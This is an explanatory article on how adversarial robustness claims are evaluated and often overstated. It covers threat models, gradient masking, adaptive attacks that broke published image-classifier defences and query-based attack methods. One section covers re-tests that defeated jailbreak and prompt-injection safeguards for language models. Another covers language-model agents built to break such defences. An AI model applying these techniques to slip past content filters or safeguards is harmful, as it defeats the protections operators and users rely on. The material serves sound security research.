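# Why black-box tests can overstate adversarial robustness, and how to state a threat model

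## What a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual example, an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes, labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the colour values of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the photograph a different label. Most plausible motives are mundane. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention malware that passes for a harmless program, advertisements that get past an ad-blocker and explicit images that get past a filter. They are more doubtful about the often-cited case of a doctored road sign that confuses a self-driving car, because few real attackers would profit from it.

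A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to stop such inputs. Some defences alter the model itself. In adversarial training, for example, developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and train it to label them correctly. Other defences leave the model unchanged and add a component, such as a step that cleans up the image beforehand or a second model that checks the first. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, divide defences by the kind of evidence behind them. The evidence for an empirical defence is how it has performed against the attacks people have tried. A certified defence comes with a guarantee, sometimes probabilistic, that no change to a given input within a stated distance will alter the model's prediction.

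### The worst case and the measured rate

A claim about small alterations needs a measure of smallness. If x is the original input and x′ is the altered one, D(x, x′) is the distance between them. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. For images, researchers often take D to be the largest change to any colour value. Those values usually run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255 the attacker can change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps.

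One common definition of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues give, is the worst-case loss for a given budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the model, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. For each image, the formula takes the highest loss over all altered versions within ε. It then averages these losses over images from the same source (𝔼 stands for expectation, or average). If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of images for which at least one permitted alteration causes a mistake.

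The formula takes the worst case over alterations but only the average over images, so a model can score well even if almost any small alteration changes its answer on some images. Jung and Szyller criticize standard evaluations for this reason. In one of their tests, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of images, while a similar attack succeeded on 91.10% of a set they had made fragile by planting wrong labels in the training data. Those images are artificial, and the 91.10% figure does not estimate a real attacker's success rate, but an average can conceal a gap this large.

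Evaluators can't find the inner maximum by trying every allowed picture. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 gives most of them 17 possible settings, so there are roughly 10^3,780 altered pictures. Evaluators therefore approximate the maximum by running an attack, which is a search for a damaging x′ within the budget. If the attack finds one, the image is vulnerable. If it doesn't, the evaluator usually can't tell whether no damaging x′ exists or the search missed it.

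The attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which an attack succeeds. Jung and Szyller count as targets only the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, since there is nothing to attack in an image the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 18 of those. The attack success rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%, and robust accuracy is 882 out of 1,000, or 88.2%. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives 98%, which overstates robust accuracy because it leaves out the 100 photographs the classifier got wrong before the attack.

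An attack success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term is misleading, because most such rates count the goals an attacker achieved and ignore how many tries each goal took. Their main case compares two ways of getting past a language model's safeguards, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method used the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison gives very little evidence about which method is better.

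### Threat models

All these figures depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. A threat model is the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities under which a defence is supposed to hold.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong label the attacker wants. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about an attacker getting a harmless program blocked.

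Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system, and they need limits. As Carlini and colleagues note, an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's stored parameters or change a picture so much that it actually shows something else, and no defence against adversarial examples is built to withstand that. The limits include the perturbation budget and the query budget, which is the number of requests the attacker may send. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, also lists how long the attack may last and whether the attacker could carry it out physically.

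Knowledge means what the attacker has learned about the system beforehand. It gets more attention below because the term "black-box" describes this knowledge.

Carlini and colleagues argue that even researchers with no interest in security should state a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a company announces only that its classifier is "robust to adversarial images". A critic pastes a picture of a cat over a picture of a dog, and the classifier's label changes. If any alteration counts, the critic has refuted the claim. But the company can reply that it never meant alterations that large, and it can give the same sort of reply to later critics.

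A stated budget makes it clear which attacks would break a robustness claim. If the makers of a defence claim robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in the L2 norm (the straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of numbers), then a successful attack of size 1.4 breaks the claim. An attack that exceeds this budget but is small by some other measure doesn't break the claim, though it may be worth publishing and may show that the defence has little practical use.

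The evidence needed to refute a robustness claim depends on the kind of claim. One counterexample inside the guaranteed distance refutes a certificate, as Jung and Szyller observe, but an empirical rate already allows for some failures. If a maker reports that attacks succeed 2% of the time, a critic who gets one doctored image through has not contradicted the report. The critic has to repeat the measurement under the same conditions and find a clearly higher rate, which is possible only if the maker has published those conditions. Readers also need to know both threat models before they can compare the 2% with a competitor's 5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or attacker goals.

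### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks into three kinds by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture, parameters and training data. The attacker can use the parameters to compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and may or may not be able to query the system. In a grey-box attack, the attacker's knowledge falls between these. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or might have data that resembles the training set.

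Papers define these labels differently. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), for example, a black-box attacker doesn't even know that a defence exists. The term "black-box" also covers two different kinds of attacker. One queries the target and uses each answer to adjust the next input. The other prepares the attack without interacting with the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this second kind, who builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a stand-in whose parameters the attacker can read, and relies on the tendency of such examples to fool other models too.

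How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the system returns. Some systems return scores, such as "dog, 0.83; wolf, 0.12", while others return only the winning label. Suppose a small change to the image lowers the dog score from 0.83 to 0.81. An attacker who receives scores knows that the change helped, but one who receives only labels gets "dog" both times and learns only that the change didn't flip the label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives an unusually clear label-only threat model. The attacker wants any wrong label, must keep the change imperceptible, and receives only the most likely label for each query, with no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities.

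Real systems rarely consist of one model that returns one answer, so two more terms are useful. A hidden component is a part of the defence that the maker assumes the attacker does not know, such as a filter, a preprocessing step, a key or a random value. Intermediate information is any signal from inside the system that reaches the attacker, such as scores, the time the system takes to answer, or an error message that reveals which of several filters blocked a request. A system can leak intermediate information about a component that its maker has carefully hidden.

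### Secret keys and secret designs

Cryptographers argued about hidden components long before classifiers existed. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. He used "secret" to refer to the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices that make up the system, not the key. These must pass through many hands, and the enemy could capture a set in any engagement. He gave the example of a Spaniard in the Napoleonic wars who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

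The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, as given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the security of a cryptographic system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon likewise assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He argued that this assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a user must expect the enemy to work out the system eventually. He also addressed the fact that codebreakers often don't know what system they face. If a codebreaker is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type can count as part of the key. The protection an unknown design gives then depends on how many plausible designs there are.

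The difference between a secret key and a secret design is thus mostly practical. A key is small and easy to replace, and its owner picks it at random from an enormous number of possibilities. A design usually comes from a short list of sensible options, a number of employees and contractors know it, and changing it means rebuilding part of the system. The principle does not oblige anyone to publish a design. Some security engineers accept it in full and still keep their designs private to make attacks harder, but they cannot count that secrecy as what makes the system secure.

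Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They write that it is not reasonable to assume a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even in a black-box threat model. They do allow a small secret that meets certain criteria. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input are one example.

### An invented upload service

A hypothetical marketplace website lets sellers post photographs but bans pictures of firearms. A resizing step first shrinks each upload to a fixed size by a method the maker keeps secret. A classifier then labels the small picture as allowed or prohibited. Pictures it allows go on to a second filter, a separate model trained on different data. A monitor also stores past uploads and looks for runs of nearly identical pictures, which might be the successive steps of an attack. The attacker is a seller who wants to get a photograph of a gun onto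 the site.

The hidden resizing step is a design secret, because every upload goes through the same step and the maker would have to retrain the classifier to change it. Shannon's way of counting applies here. If the maker chose one of five common resizing algorithms and one of twenty plausible output sizes, there are a hundred possibilities, fewer than for a two-letter password.

The maker reports that "black-box attacks succeed 2% of the time".

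A measured rate, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues, belongs to the model together with the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the testers drew their sample. Change any of the last four and the number changes, though the model is the same. The maker's sentence gives the number and one adjective. It leaves all of these questions open:

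- Is it 2% of photographs, of individual uploads, or of attackers? If a tester sent a hundred versions of one photograph and the last got through, is that one success out of one or one out of a hundred?
- How many photographs did the testers try? Two per cent of fifty is a single picture.
- Did they leave out the gun photographs that the service already let through unaltered?
- Did an attack succeed when it fooled the classifier, or only when the picture appeared on the site? And did anyone check that a buyer could still recognise the gun?
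- How large a change could the attackers make, and did the testers measure it before the resizing step or after?
- Did the attackers know that there was a resizing step, a second filter and a monitor? Could they train a surrogate on similar photographs?
- What did the service send back: a score, a label, a reason for the refusal? Did a refusal by the second filter take noticeably longer than one by the classifier?
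- Which attacks did the testers run, and did anybody design one for this particular service?
- How many uploads could each attacker make, over how many days and from how many accounts? What happened once the monitor raised a flag?
- Could an attacker work out the resizing method from the service's answers, and what would the success rate be then?

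## Why a failed attack is weak evidence of security

The marketplace's 2% is the success rate of one group of attackers. The next seller who tries to get a gun photograph past the filters may have a better method, and the 2% is not an upper bound on how often that method will work.

### A measured rate is a lower bound

Let 𝒜 be the set of all attacks that a threat model permits, and let s(a) be the success rate of an attack a against a particular defence. The best permitted attacker achieves

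$$S^{*}=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a)$$

and any attack a that a tester runs has s(a) ≤ S\*. If the tester's attack succeeds on 2% of photographs, S\* is at least 2%, give or take sampling error. It might be 2.1%, or it might be 100%.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument in terms of loss. They compare the true worst-case loss, L, with the loss L̂(f) that one particular attack f manages to cause, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

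$$\text{Obscurity}(f)=L-\hat{L}(f)\ge 0$$

A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that f fails to find.

Measuring a classifier's error rate on a random sample of unaltered photographs gives an estimate that is right on average and gets closer to the truth as the sample grows. Testing with an attack tends to overstate robustness, because the attack can miss adversarial examples, and running it on more photographs doesn't correct that. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that uses a denoising network to clean up each image before classification. Its accuracy was 75% under an evaluation like its makers' own and 0% under a stronger attack. Using more images in the first evaluation would only have made the 75% figure more precise.

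Repeated failures of an attack a can bound its success rate, s(a), but not the success rate s(b) of an attack b that nobody tried. Suppose attack a fails on all of 100 photographs. If the tries are independent, the chance of this is (1 − s(a))^100, which falls to 5% when s(a) is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.03. The tester can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 3% on s(a). With 10,000 straight failures, the bound would be about 0.03%. Both bounds apply only to photographs like the ones in the sample.

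Testers can raise the lower bound by running several attacks, if they combine the results properly. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 10 photographs out of 100 and another fools it on a different 10. Each has a 10% success rate, but an attacker who tries both gets 20 photographs through. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging, instead of reporting the attack with the best average. The attacks also have to differ from each other. Carlini and colleagues warn that two of the most popular ones are nearly identical apart from a random first step, so running both adds little.

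### Black-box attackers have fewer options

Let 𝒲 be the set of attacks open to a white-box attacker, and ℬ the set open to a black-box attacker with the same goal and perturbation budget. The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can: she can run the model on her own computer, look only at its answers and ignore its parameters. So ℬ is a subset of 𝒲, and

$$\max_{b\in\mathcal{B}} s(b)\ \le\ \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}} s(w)$$

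If no white-box attacker can succeed more than 2% of the time, then no black-box attacker can either. But a white-box attacker might succeed more often than a limit that applies only to black-box attackers.

The gap between a defence's black-box results and its actual robustness can be large. A detector called The Odds are Odd adds random noise to copies of each picture and rejects the picture if the classifier's scores shift in a suspicious way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) attacked the same defence, also on CIFAR-10, without seeing inside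 it. Against one of their attacks, the defence improved accuracy by 31.9 percentage points over an undefended classifier. The two teams used different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, but the black-box result alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it is.

### Gradient masking

Mahmood and colleagues also write that white-box robustness does not automatically mean black-box robustness. This seems to contradict the inequality above, mostly because "white-box robustness" has two meanings here. Mahmood and colleagues mean that a defence survived the white-box attacks someone ran, while the inequality is about the best possible white-box attack.

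Most white-box attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the input image. The attacker changes the image by a small step in that direction, moves it back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and repeats this tens or thousands of times. These attacks can fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

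Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an undefended classifier whose output scores are rounded to very fine steps. The rounding hardly changes which pictures fool the classifier, but it makes the scores constant within each step. The gradient there is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point. An attacker who ignores gradients can still find which changes raise the score by changing the picture slightly more and comparing the scores.

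So a black-box attack b can do better than a particular white-box attack w. When that happens,

$$s(w) < s(b) \le \max_{\mathcal{B}} s \le \max_{\mathcal{W}} s$$

and w cannot have been the best white-box attack. The black-box test has exposed a fault in the white-box test, which is why a careful evaluation includes both. Carlini and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of masking when attacks without gradients beat attacks with them. They add that attacks without gradients have a weakness of their own, since they tend to do badly against defences that use randomness.

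Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found masking to be common. Each defence's developers had claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on what the team call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from the defence's design. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. For the first type, the team replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the second, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, and for the third, they rewrote the search in terms of other variables. Working within the threat models the developers had stated, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh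 partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the team could not push the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed.

The original results for thermometer encoding, one of the seven, contained a warning sign. The defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The makers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. But adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, so the attacker with less access did better. Athalye and colleagues later reduced it to 30% with their smooth approximation. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps accuracy at roughly 50% for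 the same budget. The encoding had therefore made the model less robust, probably because the makers trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions with an attack that estimates the model's gradient by comparing scores for slightly different versions of an image, instead of computing it directly. The attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that tries to "purify" images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10%. It gained almost nothing against a model with adversarial training, whose accuracy stayed close to 47%.

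A failed black-box attack can make a model look more secure than it is, especially if the attack only transfers examples from a surrogate model. The paper introducing k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately breaks the gradient, described this as the strongest black-box attack and reported that its model resisted it. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The paper had claimed 50.0% for its best model. An attack that averaged out the jumps in the model's output, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step, reduced that to 0.16%.

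### Attacks built for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. This does not depend on the attacker's level of access. A white-box attacker can run a standard program that was not designed for the defence, while a black-box attacker can tailor an attack to what she knows about the system's design.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, the kind that *Divided We Fall* calls black-box. Researchers tuned existing attacks on existing models, so a new defence may stop those attacks for reasons that have little to do with security. Surviving such an attack is the bare minimum, and the test is informative only when the defence fails it. For example, Athalye and colleagues report that a method for detecting adversarial examples from their distance to neighbouring data missed high-confidence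 ones even when the attacker ignored the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had also used an unaware attacker to show that defences fail, in 2017. Other researchers later cited their paper to justify testing against such attackers, and Carlini and Wagner came to regret not having made their purpose explicit.

By 2020 most designers of defences had taken the advice to test adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had undergone some kind of adaptive evaluation, and broke every one. The designers had claimed white-box robustness for all thirteen, so the attacks needed no more access than those claims already allowed. Five of the CIFAR-10 results show the range, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 for Ensemble Diversity and about 8/255 for the other four.

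| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Larger steps, more of them, repeats and a second type of attack |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaging over random perturbations |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% | Removing a calculation that spoiled the gradient, then repeated attacks on every wrong class |
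| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Putting the defence's own random step inside the attack |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detector version | 30% | 11% | A loss that matches what the attacker needs |

Ensemble Diversity, a defense that trains several models to differ in their predictions, was broken mainly by better attack settings and more computation. The original evaluation ran its main attacks for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. The team tried a different published attack only after this, which lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% with a few repeats. Little of this depended on how the ensemble worked, and anyone with the developers' code and some patience could have found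 most of it.

Mixup Inference shows the effect of adaptation more clearly. It blends each picture with randomly chosen other pictures and averages the model's outputs over the blends. Without blending, the model had 42.5% accuracy under attack. With blending, it scored 63.4% against an attacker who didn't know about the defense, an apparent gain of 20.9 points. The defense's creators also tried an adaptive attack that averaged several finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many blends at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The attackers had white-box access throughout, but only 1.4 points of the gain remained once they properly accounted for the blending.

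Athalye and colleagues argue that an attack shouldn't be dismissed because it needs hundreds of steps. If two defences are equally robust but one takes one second to attack and the other takes ten, the slower one is not more robust. This is persuasive when attackers run the computation on their own machines, where they can easily spare the time. It doesn't settle whether an attack is practical when every step requires a request to somebody else's service. Whether real attackers have white-box access is also disputed.

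Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the count of thirteen out of thirteen does not estimate how often published defences fail. They did not choose the defences by result, however, and they reported every one they had picked. Not all thirteen were worthless. Another version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training still had 37% accuracy after their best attack, down from 55%, and further steps and restarts barely changed that figure.

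### Nine defences against black-box attackers

The studies by Athalye and Tramèr left open whether a defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still be useful against a weaker one. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on nine defences, including four of the thirteen above. Their measure for each defence is

$$A = D - V$$

where D is the accuracy on adversarial examples with the defence in place and V is the accuracy of an undefended classifier under the same attack.

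The study used two kinds of black-box attacker. Both trained a surrogate model and built adversarial examples on it. The "pure" attacker had the original training data but could not query the defence. The adaptive attacker had between 1% and 100% of the training data, depending on the experiment, and could also query the defence. It trained its surrogate on the labels the defence returned, which made the surrogate resemble the defended system.

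Against an adaptive attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points on each of two image sets. Some did no better than no defence. The Feature Distillation paper had already reported a black-box test of its defence, but apparently without letting the attacker query the system. When Mahmood and colleagues allowed queries, the defence did worse than an undefended classifier on pictures of clothing, and its best improvement on CIFAR-10 was 13.8 points.

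The defences that did help also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. Buffer Zones, in which several classifiers each see a differently transformed picture and must all agree, improved accuracy by 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10 but reduced it by about 17 points on ordinary pictures. Barrage of Random Transforms helped on the clothing pictures, though one version reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 15 points. On CIFAR-10, the version with the most transformations usually did worse than no defence at all.

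A small value of A may reflect a weak attack. If the undefended classifier already resists an attack 99% of the time, no defence can improve on that by more than one percentage point. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this and base their main comparisons on attacks that greatly reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy. They also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, because those do badly against randomness. The same lower-bound argument therefore applies to their figures for Buffer Zones as to everyone else's, because a different black-box attacker might do better.

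### Language-model safeguards

The work on image classifiers was several years old when researchers began testing safeguards for language models, yet many of them repeated the early mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program run with little computing power, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

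Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access: complete knowledge of the model, its output scores, or only its final answer. They assumed plenty of computing power at every level. For each defence they chose whichever of their methods looked most promising, and they checked the successes by hand. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences. For two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt, it rose from as low as 1% under a fixed set of attacks to above 95%. For a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%.

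These jumps combine the effects of longer searches, feedback on each attempt and, in some cases, knowledge of the defence. The study isolates the effect of that knowledge for one defence, which relies on a hidden check that its makers assumed the attacker wouldn't know about. An automated search with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, a rate few companies would consider secure. Full knowledge of the defence raised the rate to 95%.

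In tests of four filters that screen text for attacks, the attacker saw each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Those rates may not hold for a service that returns only a refusal, which gives the attacker less feedback. But the team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who broke every defence they faced, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. This shows how much the program missed, but it is little evidence of how a single person would do, because the participants' results were pooled.

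The twelve success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each defence on its own benchmark. The result still makes it hard to give much weight to a near-zero success rate from a fixed list of old attacks.

### Testing the attack

To check whether a failed attack was too weak, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds it.

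For each test picture, the evaluator keeps all of the defended network except its last layer, then trains a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies of the picture from copies altered by the full permitted amount. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the modified network gives the original picture one label and some permitted alteration of it the other, so an adversarial example is certain to exist. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified network. If the attack can't find an adversarial example there, its failure against the original network is weak evidence of security.

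Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, several of which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had previously broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failure shows that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence is insecure. An evaluation must pass to be credible, but passing isn't enough, since the planted example may be easier to find than a real one.

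Some weak attacks can be recognised without a special test. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the picture altogether. Error Correcting Codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to half the full colour range, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey. No classifier can sort identical grey pictures into ten classes with 40% accuracy, so the attack must have been failing. The paper had presented the same accuracy curve as evidence that its defence did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell as the allowed change grew.

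Designing an adaptive attack has traditionally taken an expert, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion by giving language-model agents each defence's paper and code and asking for adversarial images that beat it. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. The agents used models from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. A developer who relies on nobody taking the trouble to study a defence is taking a bigger risk than in 2020.

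A proof covers untried attacks too, because it puts an upper bound on what any permitted attacker can achieve. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover a specific set of pictures and guarantee nothing about others. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the changes they cover are also typically smaller than a person would notice, so an attacker can exceed the limit with a change that nobody sees. Adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, as it did in 2018, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and gives protection that doesn't carry over to other threat models.

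## What an attacker can learn from a system's answers

A seller who wants to get a gun photograph past a marketplace's classifier can't read the classifier's parameters, but she gets an answer to every upload. With enough answers, she can train an imitation of the classifier and attack that, estimate the classifier's gradient, or follow the boundary between images it allows and images it prohibits.

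### Training a surrogate

An attacker who has no surrogate can train one on the target's own answers, then use it to build adversarial examples for the target.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained through an online service, MetaMind. The service returned only a label for each picture. The team collected labels for 150 digits and trained a surrogate on them, but they needed many more pictures. Random noise didn't work, probably because it looks nothing like a digit. Instead they made a new picture from each old one:

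$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{t}(x)\big)$$

Here t is the label the target gave to x, F_t is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is a small step. The surrogate's output changes quickly in the direction of the new picture, so the target's label for that picture is especially informative. The team sent the new pictures to the target, retrained the surrogate on the larger set and repeated the process. The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

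The finished surrogate classified only 81% of ordinary digits correctly, but the target mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on it. When the team started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was only 67% accurate, but the target still mislabelled 78.72%. The surrogate's labels have to change at roughly the same inputs as the target's, which is possible even when the surrogate gets many ordinary pictures wrong. Against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively.

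Those rates somewhat overstate the attack's success because they include digits that the targets got wrong before any alteration, about 8% for Amazon and Google. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.3 of the range from black to white, more than nine times the 8/255 common in tests on colour pictures. A person can still read a digit after a change that large, but would notice it.

An attacker can also use a surrogate to get round gradient masking, because the surrogate is trained in the ordinary way and its gradients are intact. Papernot and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's gradients near its training data. A one-step gradient attack on the defended model failed, but the same attack through a surrogate succeeded at every defence setting they tested.

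*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that many researchers later used this surrogate attack to show that their own defences were robust in a black-box setting. The attack is a poor test of robustness because its success depends so much on the surrogate. In one of Papernot and colleagues' experiments, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the surrogate's architecture, and the surrogates were all small networks for reading digits. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that attacks guided by surrogates weaken considerably when the surrogate and the target have very different architectures, or when their training data come from different sources. Attackers can improve their results by training several different surrogates.

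### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the system returns scores, the attacker does not need a surrogate model. Let M(x) be the margin for input x, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A picture of a dog that gets "dog, 0.83; wolf, 0.12" has a margin of 0.71. The attacker tries to push M(x) below zero, which changes the label.

To find out how one colour value affects the margin, she sends one copy of the picture with that value slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered:

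$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{M(x+h\,e_i)-M(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here h is the size of the change and e_i is a picture that is zero everywhere except for a 1 at colour value i. Doing this for every i gives the whole gradient with no knowledge of the network, but it takes two queries per colour value. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

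*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made the method usable mainly by computing only part of the gradient at a time. The attack estimates the slope for 128 values and changes those before moving on. It can also search for a coarse change of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and stretch it over the full picture. When progress stalls, it can switch to a finer grid and concentrate on the regions where earlier changes were largest, usually near the main object. The estimates are rough, but an attacker often needs little more than the sign of each slope. The attack did about as well as a leading white-box attack. It also worked on a large photograph classifier, for which Chen and colleagues considered Papernot's surrogate method hardly practical.

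Another way to save queries is to change all the colour values at once, in a random pattern u, and see what happens to the margin. With m such patterns the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{M(x+\mu u_j)-M(x)}{\mu}\,u_j$$

where μ is a small step. Patterns that raise the margin a lot get a large weight, and patterns that lower it get a negative one. Fifty patterns cost 51 queries instead of 301,056. The saving has a price: for a picture of this size, fifty purely random patterns give an estimate about 89° away from the true gradient, when a useless direction would be 90° away. Attackers make up for this by taking many steps and by choosing patterns in which neighbouring pixels change together, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

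Random search doesn't use the gradient. The attacker makes a random change and keeps it only if the margin falls. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each change is a square patch at a random position, and the alteration stays close to the largest size allowed. Gradient masking doesn't affect this attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind.

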